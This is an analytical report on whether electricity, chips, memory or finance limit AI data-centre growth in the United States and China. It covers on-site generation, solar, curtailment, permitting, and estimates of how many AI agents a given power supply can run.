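Large turbines are the most efficient, but they take years to get, so developers buy smaller equipment. The lead times and costs in the table come from Pandey and colleagues, except the delivery time for fuel cells, which comes from Rabobank.

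| Equipment | Lead time | Cost per kW | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 | Factories heavily booked |
| Small industrial turbines | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 | Slower to start, less efficient |
| Piston engines | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | Many units to maintain |
| Fuel cells running on natural gas | About 3 months | $3,000–4,000 | High price; parts last 5–6 years |

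Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it. They cause little local pollution, so they are also easier to get permits for.

Rabobank puts the cost of on-site power at 10 to 16.5 cents per kWh, compared with 9 to 9.5 cents for grid power. The difference of 0.5 to 7.5 cents adds $4 million to $66 million a year for a constant 100 MW load. Advertised costs can be much lower because they cover only generation. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) found that an efficient gas plant generates electricity for 4.7 cents per kWh, but that a complete supply for the site costs about 11.4 cents, including standby charges. The paper concludes that no alternative is cheaper than a grid connection.

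Much of the extra cost comes from spare generators. The American grid delivers power 99.93% of the time, and a single power plant can match that only if it can keep running while some of its generators are broken or under repair. Pandey and colleagues describe a site that needs 200 MW and installs 26 engines of 11 MW each, or 286 MW in total. Normally 23 of them run at about 80% of full output. If one fails, the others raise their output slightly, and three more are available to cover repairs or emergencies.

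At $1,850 per kW, these engines cost $529 million. Spread over 20 years at 7% interest, this adds 2.8 cents to each kWh if the site runs at full load. If the owner scraps the engines after three years, they add 11.5 cents. In practice, the owner would keep them as backup once the grid connection arrives, so it would not need to buy diesel generators. Even at 11.5 cents per kWh, three years of use would cost a 200 MW site about $600 million, little more than half the cost of a one-year delay.

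A data-centre operator that owns its power plant also bears the plant's capital, operating and reliability risks (S&P Global, 2026), which a utility would normally take on. AI training makes it harder to supply power reliably because its demand can rise or fall by megawatts in less than a second. On a large grid, thousands of other machines absorb some of the change, but an isolated site needs batteries, flywheels or similar equipment to keep its supply stable.

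On-site gas isn't always faster than the grid. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes a grid-connected competitor that passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Stargate had a fifth as much. It also reports that Crusoe, the company building the Abilene site, spends $19.2 billion per gigawatt on buildings and gas plants, compared with $9 to $11 billion for typical buildings without chips. Generators would explain only about $3.3 billion per gigawatt of the difference, assuming they cost $2,000 per kW and have 64% more capacity than the computing equipment needs (the ratio at another large Texas site).

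Still, developers have ordered a great deal of on-site power. Cleanview, an energy research firm, found that AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had signed leases for more than 10 GW. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters*, counted 75 GW of binding orders by September 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028, and say that newer suppliers of engines and fuel cells have made the shortage of large turbines easier to overcome than many people had feared. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see on-site generation as a temporary solution for most projects. They expect it to work well for hundreds of megawatts, but think it will be hard to power sites of several gigawatts with gas turbines alone.

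### Solar power with batteries

Solar panels are cheap, quick to manufacture and free of fuel costs. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* finds that solar power with storage has the most predictable costs, because it costs very little to run once the owner has paid for the equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite research suggesting that solar with storage could compete with gas turbines on cost in very sunny places, such as the American Southwest, Australia and Spain.

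The main limit is the size of the installation. If panels in a desert average a quarter of their rated output, supplying a constant 100 MW takes at least 400 MW of panels. At a typical six acres per megawatt, those would cover 2,400 acres, or nearly four square miles. Running the site on batteries for 16 hours would take 1,600 MWh of storage, and getting through several cloudy winter days in a row would take more panels, more batteries or a gas generator.

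*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* assumes that developers can get land without delay, an assumption that matters much more for solar power than for gas. A developer of solar sites over 100 MW told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permitting was the biggest obstacle, because solar farms take up so much land. If permitting four square miles of solar panels takes a year longer than permitting a few acres of engines, solar power loses most of its advantage.

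A site can also use solar power to reduce the grid connection it needs. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) presents a method that takes a developer's budget for panels and batteries and finds the smallest connection that would keep the site running. Repeating the calculation for different budgets shows how much each extra dollar reduces the connection. Delaying some computing work by a few hours reduces it further and can replace some of the batteries. A smaller connection may fit within the capacity already available nearby, in which case the developer doesn't have to wait for a new line.

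### Using less power at peak times

Grids need enough capacity for the busiest few hours of the year, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. A data centre can use this spare capacity if it accepts curtailment, which means drawing less power from the grid for short periods when the grid is strained.

In 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand existing American power stations could supply on these terms. According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, they found room for 76 GW if the new customers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, and 98 GW if they cut it by 0.5%. The smaller cut equals shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, or running at half power for 44 hours.

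This costs very little. At $200 million of revenue a month, a 100 MW site would lose about $6 million a year from a cut of 0.25%, or about 1% of what a one-year delay would cost it. Utilities have long offered customers lower prices for using less at peak times, but electricity is too small a part of a data centre's costs for a discount to be attractive. Hyperdimensional proposes offering faster connections instead. Texas already offers power plants a similar bargain, connecting them before it finishes upgrading the grid and restricting their output when lines are full. Connecting a project there takes two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country.

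Curtailment may free up less than 76 GW in practice. The estimate covers only power stations, and a new site would still need lines and a transformer that could carry its full load at other times. The spare capacity is unevenly spread, and new customers have used some of it since 2025. The IEA is more cautious, estimating that the United States and the European Union combined have room for 110 GW if data centres reduce their demand 1% of the time. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues warn that spare capacity will run out by 2027, but this doesn't contradict the Duke estimate, because they count the power available at peak times, when a flexible data centre would cut back.

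AI companies might also refuse to stop. Pausing a training run for two days is less likely to ruin it than it sounds, because training software regularly saves its progress and can restart from the last saved point, but one reader of Hyperdimensional thought a developer would never take the risk. Pandey and colleagues also point out that training doesn't need especially reliable power, since large GPU clusters often break down anyway. Inference may be harder to interrupt, because demand for electricity often peaks on hot weekday afternoons, when many customers are at work and using AI. The operator could send their requests to another region or run on batteries for a few hours, but it would have to pay for spare machines or storage.

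### Spreading the work over several sites

A developer that can't find 1 GW of power in one place might find 200 MW at each of five sites, and could then train one model across all five. Each site would process a different part of the training data, and the sites would regularly combine the resulting updates to the model.

Splitting a training run across sites takes a lot of communication, because the sites must combine their updates to the model. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, the updates come to 2 terabytes, which take 16 seconds to send over a link that carries a terabit per second. If the sites did this after every step, the chips could spend much of their time waiting. Developers can build faster links, compress the updates or exchange them less often, though less frequent exchanges can make training less effective. Splitting the work doesn't reduce the total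 power it needs, so it helps with crowded local grids but not with a national shortage of generation.

Inference is easier to divide because each request can go to a different site. *Coordinating Distributed AI Servers with Industrial Loads to Reduce Grid-Interconnection Needs* (2026) modelled putting AI servers in factories, which already have grid connections. New large data centres would need 1,488 MW of connections to do the same work. Servers in factories would need 556 to 576 MW of additional capacity, or 30 MW if the factories could pass work to one another. Over 99% of the sites would then need less than 0.1 MW each, whereas the typical AI data centre in Epoch AI's database peaks at 182 MW.

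These savings apply only to grid connections. Somebody would still have to install, secure and repair servers at a very large number of small sites, and such equipment would be of little use for training a leading model.

### Building abroad

An American developer would save little time by building in another country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the typical time from project approval to first operation, averaging sites that wait for the grid with sites that start on their own generators. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24, the United Kingdom at 34, South Korea at 40 and Germany at 42. They have only low to moderate confidence in the figures outside the United States, which rely on few projects.

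A site in the UAE is estimated to be worth about 3.5% more than an American one because of its shorter wait for power and other advantages. But that estimate does not account for the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, in which an Iranian drone hit an Amazon data centre in the Gulf. By one estimate, the price of war insurance in the region rose nineteen-fold. In a scenario where a long war delayed construction by a year and raised other costs, the UAE site would be worth 7.8% less than the American one.

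In a model of ten countries by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, India's cheap labour doesn't make up for its slow grid. Construction costs much less there than in the United States, but the wait for a grid-connected site is 39 months, and India ranks lower overall. It would rank above the United States if it could build as fast as the UAE. One more year of waiting for American developers would move the United States from second to fifth.

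Moving a project within the United States can save more time than moving it abroad. A developer facing a seven-year queue in Northern Virginia could save years by building in a part of Texas with spare capacity or easier permits for gas generators.

### Local opposition and household bills

Developers also need permission to build, which is becoming harder to get. In local ballots on November 3, 2026, voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 measures. Such votes usually happen where there is already a dispute, so the result overstates opposition elsewhere. But in a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area.

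In July 2026 New York became the first state to halt new data-centre construction statewide, with the halt planned to last one year. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports similar moratoriums in 127 other American jurisdictions. In the first quarter of 2026, opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. A developer can move a blocked project, but it may have to find new land and start again at the back of a different queue for power. If that takes a year, the delay costs roughly $543 million per 100 MW, more than most developers would ever pay in extra electricity charges.

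The main complaint about data centres is that they raise household electricity bills, and it has some basis. In a *Nature Energy* study of four American grids, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern part of California's Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Wholesale prices make up 30 to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add about 6 to 10% to the bill if suppliers passed all of it on.

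Feng and You also found that data centres paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth, or $3.12 billion out of $8.25 billion. Other customers are likely to cover part of the rest, and the burden falls most heavily on poorer and rural households. Korolov cites another study, by researchers at four universities, that projects data centres will raise average electricity costs by 6% to 29% by 2030. That range is too wide to be much use for estimating a particular household's bill.

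Some states have responded by requiring developers to supply their own power, beginning with Delaware in August 2026. Such a rule raises the developer's electricity cost by up to 7.5 cents per kWh, on Rabobank's figures. It adds little delay for a developer that already planned to install its own generators, but it could add a lot for one that had found a site with spare grid capacity and now has to wait for engines and an air permit.

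Both sides may be better off if developers have to pay for grid upgrades. The largest American technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, and the $5.13 billion that data centres left unpaid on those four grids in 2025 is less than 1% of that. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest giving faster approval to developers who pay for new generation and grid upgrades. Getting approval three months sooner would be worth $178 million for a 100 MW site.

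## Testing which input is scarcest

An AI data centre needs both power and chips, and adding more of one does little to replace the other, so its output depends on which runs out first. If a site has *P* watts and generates *e* tokens per joule, its power supply allows *P* × *e* tokens a second. If it has *N* chips that can each generate *s* tokens a second, the chips allow *N* × *s*. The site produces the smaller of the two.

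Suppose a site has 100 MW of power, generates 2 tokens per joule, and has 50,000 chips that can each generate 5,000 tokens a second. It has enough power for 200 million tokens a second and enough chips for 250 million, so power is the binding constraint and a fifth of the chips are idle. Another 10 MW would add 20 million tokens a second, while another 10,000 chips would not increase output.

Nobody can run this experiment on a whole industry, so people look for signs of scarcity instead.

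| Sign | Input it suggests is short | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips idle for want of power | Power | The building is late |
| Powered halls idle for want of chips | Chips or memory | One supplier is late |
| Rising prices for renting chips | Computing of any kind | New uses make old chips more valuable |
| Rationed users | Computing of any kind | Flat-rate customers cost too much |
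| Projects stopped for lack of money | Finance | Lenders doubt that particular project |

Rental prices and rationing are weak evidence about whether power is scarce, because a rented chip comes with its electricity. A high rent shows that working chips are scarce but not why. A better test would be to compare the resale price of an unplugged chip with the rent for an empty data-center hall that has power. If power were short, the hall's rent would rise and the chip's resale price would fall.

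### Signs from operators

The best-known example of idle chips comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. According to ruima, a newsletter by the technology analyst Rui Ma, Nadella said in late 2025 that Microsoft was now better described as short of power than short of GPUs. The chips would sit idle without "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with electricity connected.

This is good evidence that more chips would not have helped Microsoft at the time. It is weaker evidence that electricity alone was the constraint, because a warm shell also needs walls, cooling and wiring, so a shortage of builders could have left the same chips in storage.

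The evidence since then is mixed. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, and attributes this to a shortage of electrical equipment. Bryant's column *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (2026) lists a wider range of causes, including labour shortages and permits.

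Some companies have put the risk in writing. *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (刘, 2026), a report on America's power shortage for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a dispute over a large data centre in New Mexico, where regulators blocked a permit for the gas pipeline that would supply the site. In September 2026 the cloud company Oracle notified the developer that events outside their control might delay the project, and that it would postpone its payments if the site wasn't running on time in 2028. Anthropic also named access to electricity as a major business risk in its share sale prospectus.

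But chips are scarce too. According to a November 2026 overview in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings, demand for AI chips is still ahead of supply, despite very fast growth in production. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Companies might hoard some chips they can't yet use, but they probably wouldn't keep competing for more if most were going into storage.

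Users have noticed a shortage as well. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* says that a customer who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much, so a $20 subscription needs a limit even when computing is plentiful. Peak-hour quotas are better evidence of a shortage than general limits are, because heavy use costs the provider about the same at night.

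Providers also send easy questions to smaller models, as ChatGPT does in its automatic mode. This saves both chip time and electricity, so it doesn't show which the provider needs more.

### The case that power comes first

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. It argues that developers care far more about how soon they can get power than about its price, citing xAI's rented gas generators in Memphis, which cost much more to run than a large power station. It also argues that the largest cloud companies couldn't power the chips they already had.

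CSIS attributes the shortage to the kinds of power stations the country has built. The rated capacity of American generators grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025, to 1,318 GW. But grid operators plan for the hours of highest demand, and some generators are much less dependable then. When planning for those hours, the operator of the largest American grid counts 95% of a nuclear plant's rated capacity, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar.

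On those figures, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 2.5 GW of wind or 6.5 GW of solar. CSIS estimates that as utilities closed coal plants and built wind and solar farms, rated capacity rose while dependable capacity stayed flat or fell. That caused little trouble while national demand barely grew. Once demand started to rise, each new gigawatt of data centres needed another gigawatt of dependable capacity in the same region.

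This argument is strong for the grid at peak hours, but weaker for data centres that use their own generators or reduce their demand at those hours, as many developers now plan to do.

### The case that power will keep up

In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in the essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Their colleague Ostrovsky also argued, in July 2026, that American energy production would "probably" keep up with data centres.

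Ostrovsky, unlike CSIS, attributes the long stagnation in American power generation to stagnant demand. After inflation, the national price of electricity has stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s, and it should have risen if suppliers had been struggling to meet demand. Power is cheap next to chips, so he expects developers to pay for new gas turbines and solar farms or use less power at peak times.

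Ostrovsky uses the same xAI site as CSIS to support the opposite conclusion. CSIS emphasises the high price xAI paid for power, while Ostrovsky emphasises how quickly the company got that power, opening a 140 MW data centre in 122 days. The two readings are compatible, but one company's success with 140 MW is weak evidence that the whole industry could do the same with tens of gigawatts.

Ostrovsky estimates that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 if growth continues, compared with the 120 GW that all of American industry used on average in 2025. He concedes that data centres would already be reducing their demand at peak times if it were easy.

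Forecasts of a power shortage depend on developers having chips to plug in. According to 刘, Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to need 97 GW by 2028 and to fall 70 GW short, or 33 GW short after counting on-site power plants. Its earlier estimates of the shortfall were 44 GW, quoted by The Daily Star, and 47 GW, quoted in the University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* (2026).

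If the missing 70 GW were all for Vera Rubin systems, developers would need about 249,000 racks and $3.3 trillion for the racks and buildings. They might run out of chips or money before power. The forecast is useful for planning power stations, but it doesn't show that electricity will be the scarcest input in 2028.

### Chips, memory and money

*3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, ranks memory and processor production as tighter constraints than power. Patel expected a severe shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, but thought the United States could add 20 GW of power a year with gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. The summary mentions premiums of 50% or more for renting chips at short notice.

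Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, at the same firm, warn that the grid will soon run out of spare capacity, but they expect most new data centres to generate their own power from 2028. Many manufacturers sell engines for generating power, but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and memory, so more money tends to produce extra power sooner than extra chips.

Prices give some support to this view. Bernstein estimated in 2025 that Nvidia makes about $10 billion in gross profit on a 1 GW site. On Rabobank's figures, on-site power costs up to 7.5 cents per kWh more than grid power, or up to $3.3 billion over five years for a constant gigawatt. The markup buyers pay on chips is therefore about three times the premium they pay to get power early. But Nvidia's markup also reflects weak competition, and the comparison partly misses the shortage of grid power, which causes long waits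 rather than high prices.

The Information argues that money is the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of data-centre demand by 2030. The total investment could approach $7 trillion. The article introduces a discussion with executives from CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, specialist cloud companies that depend more on borrowing than Google or Microsoft does.

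Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) tests this idea on Anthropic. When the company announced a $50 billion investment in computing in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the project, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

About $34.5 billion of this debt pays for more than 1 GW of TPU systems. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, with similar support from Google.

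Lenders charge 5.75% interest on the $24 billion portion of the debt that Broadcom's promise covers. They charge 8.5% on a $4.5 billion portion that the promise doesn't cover and that the borrower repays last. At 8.5%, the larger portion would cost another $660 million a year, roughly what a gigawatt site spends on electricity. Anthropic could probably afford that, but nobody knows whether lenders would have lent $24 billion without the promise.

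Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be what limits leading developers in the near term. That seems right for a company with fast-growing revenue and rich suppliers who want it to expand. Weaker companies have more trouble raising money. Latitude Media reports that Fermi, a start-up planning a very large gas-powered campus in Texas, has no publicly announced customers. A prospective tenant cancelled a $150 million deal to help pay for construction, and Fermi's share price fell 34% in a day.

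Money may also become scarcer as projects grow. Epoch AI says capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and thinks that greatly accelerating the production of computing would require dramatic changes in the economy.

### Demand for tokens and the supply of computing

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. To estimate supply, it used the throughput method described earlier to calculate how many tokens a second a trillion-weight model could generate on the 48,000 racks of GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Those racks made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

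Supply grows as companies install more chips and as the chips improve. Total calculating speed was rising 3.4-fold a year and memory speed 4.1-fold. Running a model requires both, so Epoch AI used the slower rate.

Demand is harder to estimate. The tenfold figure comes from the growth in tokens processed by Google and in the research group Exponential View's estimates of tokens processed by all providers. Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers might use. Of about 30 million engineers worldwide, roughly 47% used AI daily. If they all used as much as Meta's employees or Apple's heaviest users, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

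At these two growth rates, demand rises 2.9-fold relative to supply each year. The table shows how long the engineers' demand would take to exceed the racks' capacity if both rates continued.

| Tokens in each prompt | Capacity, output tokens per second | Years until demand exceeds it, low estimate of demand | Years, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 | 0.4 |
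| 128,000 | 500 million | 0.8 | Already exceeded |

So the shortage could already exist or be four years away. This range doesn't account for other chips, other users or the computing that developers need for training.

The growth figure for demand also has a basic weakness, because it counts only tokens that providers served. Providers must therefore have found enough capacity for tenfold growth, perhaps by using smaller models, better software or machines that had been idle. Rapid growth in use is a reason to expect a shortage, but it doesn't measure how many requests went unmet. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know the size of the models behind these tokens, and that changing prices affected demand.

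In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity for the work agents do had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had risen 2.6-fold. Epoch's new measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as calculating speed. Even if supply kept growing 4.6-fold a year, demand that grew tenfold a year would more than double relative to supply each year.

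None of these estimates measures electricity. Epoch AI counts the chips that companies have bought and assumes that they all have power. If many did not yet have power, the supply of tokens would be lower than estimated, partly for lack of power. The growth rates alone can't show whether this is the case.

Growth in power alone couldn't meet a tenfold rise in demand for tokens within a year. If chips became 40% more efficient in that time and nothing else changed, ten times as many tokens would need about seven times as much power. That would mean going from 30 GW in late 2025 to more than 200 GW within a year. Chip factories couldn't grow that fast either. Epoch AI expects the price of large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which would reduce the need for both power and chips.

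Growth rates can mislead about which input is scarcest, because a slow-growing input isn't scarce until users have exhausted any surplus. For example, a teaching tool from Stanford University treats energy as the bottleneck because it assumes that energy capacity grows most slowly, at 15% a year, compared with 28% for memory bandwidth, 35% for network capacity and 45% for chip production. But 15% more power supports 61% more computing if chips also become 40% more efficient.

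### What the largest sites show

The power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. At these rates, power grows 2.3-fold a year and computing 3.3-fold, so computing per watt improved by about 43% a year, consistent with the 40% annual improvement in hardware efficiency.

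Power shortages therefore haven't stopped the largest sites from growing. But these sites are the ones that got the power they needed, so their growth doesn't show how many other projects are still waiting for it. The largest sites might also have grown faster with more electricity.

Current plans suggest that the record will grow more slowly. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW of computing equipment in the second quarter of 2028. The record was 1,037 MW in November 2026, so it would be doubling about every 16 months. At the recent pace, it would pass 3,500 MW by the same quarter. Many of the estimates could be wrong by up to 40%, and developers may still announce larger projects. They may also be choosing to spread their computing over more sites.

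### A site with a fixed gigawatt

The value of efficiency depends on whether an operator could sell more tokens if it had more power. A site that draws a constant gigawatt and can't get more would pay $876 million a year for electricity at 10 cents per kWh. Its annual revenue would be about $11 billion at the revenue per megawatt that Pandey and colleagues estimated for an AI cloud company.

If new software doubles the number of tokens per joule without requiring new chips, an operator that already serves every customer it can find can halve its electricity bill. An operator with customers waiting can instead use the same power to sell twice as many tokens.

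| After doubling tokens per joule | Too few customers | Too little power |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | Same as before | Twice as many |
| Power drawn | 0.5 GW | 1 GW |
| Yearly electricity bill | $0.44 billion | $0.88 billion |
| Yearly revenue, at the old price per token | $11 billion | $22 billion |
| Yearly gain | $0.44 billion | $11 billion |

The same improvement is worth 25 times as much when power is the limit. The saving in the middle column is the most the operator could achieve, since some equipment draws power even when idle. With its grid connection full, the operator might also rent the freed half-gigawatt to another company, which would make efficiency worth more than the saving on the bill.

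Huang's estimate makes the gap even larger. 刘 reports that Huang told a conference in Berlin that every quarter's delay to a 1 GW data centre costs about $10 billion in revenue. That implies $40 billion a year, so doubling the output would be worth about 90 times the saving on electricity. Huang sells the chips, so he has an interest in a high figure. He may also have counted revenue from AI services, which is larger than the revenue from renting out computing.

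The extra tokens may sell for less than the old ones, especially if every operator becomes more efficient at once. At $11 billion of revenue, selling twice as many tokens would still add more revenue than halving the electricity bill would save, unless the price per token fell by 48% or more.

An operator gains less if it has to buy new chips to get the improvement. The racks for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin cost $32 billion, or about $5.4 billion a year over six years. If the new chips only doubled the output of the old ones, this cost would reduce the yearly gain from $11 billion to about $5.6 billion, still nearly 13 times the saving on electricity. Ibarra and colleagues found an improvement much larger than a doubling in early tests.

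This is why chip buyers care about performance per watt even though electricity is cheap. When a site is using all its available power, a more efficient chip lets it serve more customers, so the chip's maker can charge far more for it than the value of the electricity it saves. If chips are scarce and the site has spare power, buyers should care more about how many tokens each chip can generate, even if it uses more electricity.

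Operators face the same choice when they set chip speed. Suppose that cutting a chip's power by 20% makes it 10% slower. An operator with a fixed power supply could then run 25% more chips and produce 12.5% more tokens. An operator that couldn't get more chips would produce 10% fewer tokens. Even at the site limited by power, the extra racks would cost about $1.35 billion a year and bring in about $1.4 billion at the lower revenue figure, so the operator would barely gain. At Huang's revenue figure, the racks would bring in $5 billion.

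### The United States and China

Power is easier to get in China than in the United States, but advanced chips are harder to get. *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes Rui Ma, who wrote after touring Chinese AI centres in 2025 that people there treated energy as "a given". South China Morning Post reports that China added about 445 GW of generating capacity in the first eleven months of 2025, nearly fifteen times the world's AI capacity at the end of that year.

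Much of the new Chinese capacity depends on the weather, so 445 GW overstates the supply available at any moment. But even if all of it were solar and grid operators could count on only 13% of it at peak hours, that would still be 58 GW. The Daily Star cites a forecast that China's renewables will generate 5,500 TWh in 2030, over eleven times what the country's data centres are expected to need.

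Memory is the first constraint on China's chip supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei's large disadvantage in memory to shrink by 2028 as Chinese production grows. The performance of each chip will then matter more, because Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory should widen from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as China supplied, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

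Software makes the shortage worse. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and buggy. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, and otherwise to accept higher costs on Chinese ones.

A shipment of chips would therefore help China much more than a new power station. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The council uses this estimate to argue for strict export controls. Each H200 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.7 kW with its share of other equipment, so the whole shipment would need around 5 GW. China added nearly ninety times that much generating capacity in those eleven months of 2025.

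Huawei's data centre at Horinger shows how China can use plentiful power to make up for weaker chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 170 MW for computing equipment and the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 480 H100s per megawatt. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 supported the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or roughly 900 per megawatt. Horinger gets about half as much computing from each megawatt, and the true gap is probably wider because OpenAI's power figure includes cooling.

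Epoch AI expects Horinger to have the computing power of 141,000 H100s on 351 MW by early 2028, or only about 400 H100s per megawatt. An American operator already using its full grid connection would lose a lot of revenue if its efficiency fell this low. For Huawei, the main cost is a larger electricity bill, as long as it can keep getting the chips and the extra power.

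## How many AI workers a given power supply can run

Electricity for an AI worker can cost almost nothing while most of the people who want one go without. If the supply of power is fixed, it can run only so many workers at once, and offering more money for electricity just moves workers from one employer to another. Showing that electricity is cheap doesn't answer this argument, which depends on a simple division:

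number of workers = available power ÷ average power per worker

The figures for available power and power per worker have to cover the same equipment. If the available power is for a whole site, the power per worker must include a share of the site's cooling and electrical losses.

### The count on today's chips

The heavy coding agent described earlier writes 25 million output tokens a day. It uses about 9 kWh a day (an average of 0.36 kW) with 25,000-token prompts and about 104 kWh (4.3 kW) with 128,000-token prompts. A gigawatt could therefore run about 2.8 million of these agents with the shorter prompts, or about 230,000 with the longer ones.

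The world has about 30 million software engineers. Giving each one such worker would take 11 GW with medium prompts, a little over a third of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. With long prompts it would take 130 GW, more than four times that capacity, even though each worker would draw less power than four American households.

Counting chips gives a similar answer. Writing 25 million tokens a day means writing 289 a second. Epoch AI estimated that the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could produce 6 billion output tokens a second with medium prompts, enough for about 20 million heavy workers. With long prompts they could produce 500 million, enough for about 1.7 million workers. (The agreement isn't independent evidence, because the energy figures come from the same estimates of throughput.)

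Those racks held about 40% of the world's AI computing power. If all the other chips served as many tokens per unit of computing power, the totals would be about 52 million workers with medium prompts and 4 million with long ones. Developers would have to stop training new models to reach those totals. If they kept half their computing power for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, the totals would halve.

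The counts also assume that every machine is always busy, but Smith and colleagues assume that inference servers in 2030 will run at a fifth of full output and draw about 36% of their rated power. At those rates, a site limited by the size of its grid connection would run a fifth as many workers on average, while a site limited by the energy it can use in a year would run a little over half as many, because servers draw less power when they have less to do. A service that mostly runs agents may get closer to the full count, because agents can work through the night, when chatbot users leave machines idle.

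### What counts as a worker

These calculations define a "worker" as a quantity of tokens, which isn't the same as a replacement for a person. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 output tokens a second. At that speed, it takes about eight agents running around the clock to write 25 million tokens a day, so the heavy worker is closer to a small team than to one person.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each use an average of about a million output tokens a day. If a worker uses that many, the same racks could serve about 520 million workers with medium prompts instead of 20 million. The definition of a worker therefore changes the answer about 25-fold.

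Another way is to count agents while they are running. In the tests by Zeinali and colleagues, a GLM 5.2 agent drew about 316 watts, not counting cooling. If each agent needs 0.6 kW in total, including cooling and other unmetered equipment, a gigawatt could run about 1.7 million of them at once. Working 168 hours a week, they would put in as many hours as about 7 million people on a 40-hour week.

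That isn't the same as the output of 7 million employees, because the agents fail some tasks, need checking and can't do physical work. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand copies reviewing each other's work are less useful than a thousand colleagues would be. But an agent may finish in minutes a report that would take a person most of a day. Headcounts are useful for comparing power supplies, but they are a poor guide to how many jobs AI could do.

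### Dividing up the world's electricity

Cannell applied the same division to the whole world in 2023. Byrnes had argued that a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power, or 20 kW, would be cheap to run. Cannell largely agreed, but pointed out that the world produced less than 5 TW (5,000 GW), enough for fewer than 250 million such machines even if all of it went to AI.

If Cannell meant electricity, 5 TW was a generous ceiling, since the world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, an average of 3.3 TW. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts 30,700 TWh in 2027, or 3.5 TW. The table uses the 2025 figure.

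| Power per worker | Workers per gigawatt | Workers on all the world's electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 kW (heavy agent, medium prompts) | 2.8 million | 9 billion |
| 1 kW (Cannell's 2022 estimate) | 1 million | 3.3 billion |
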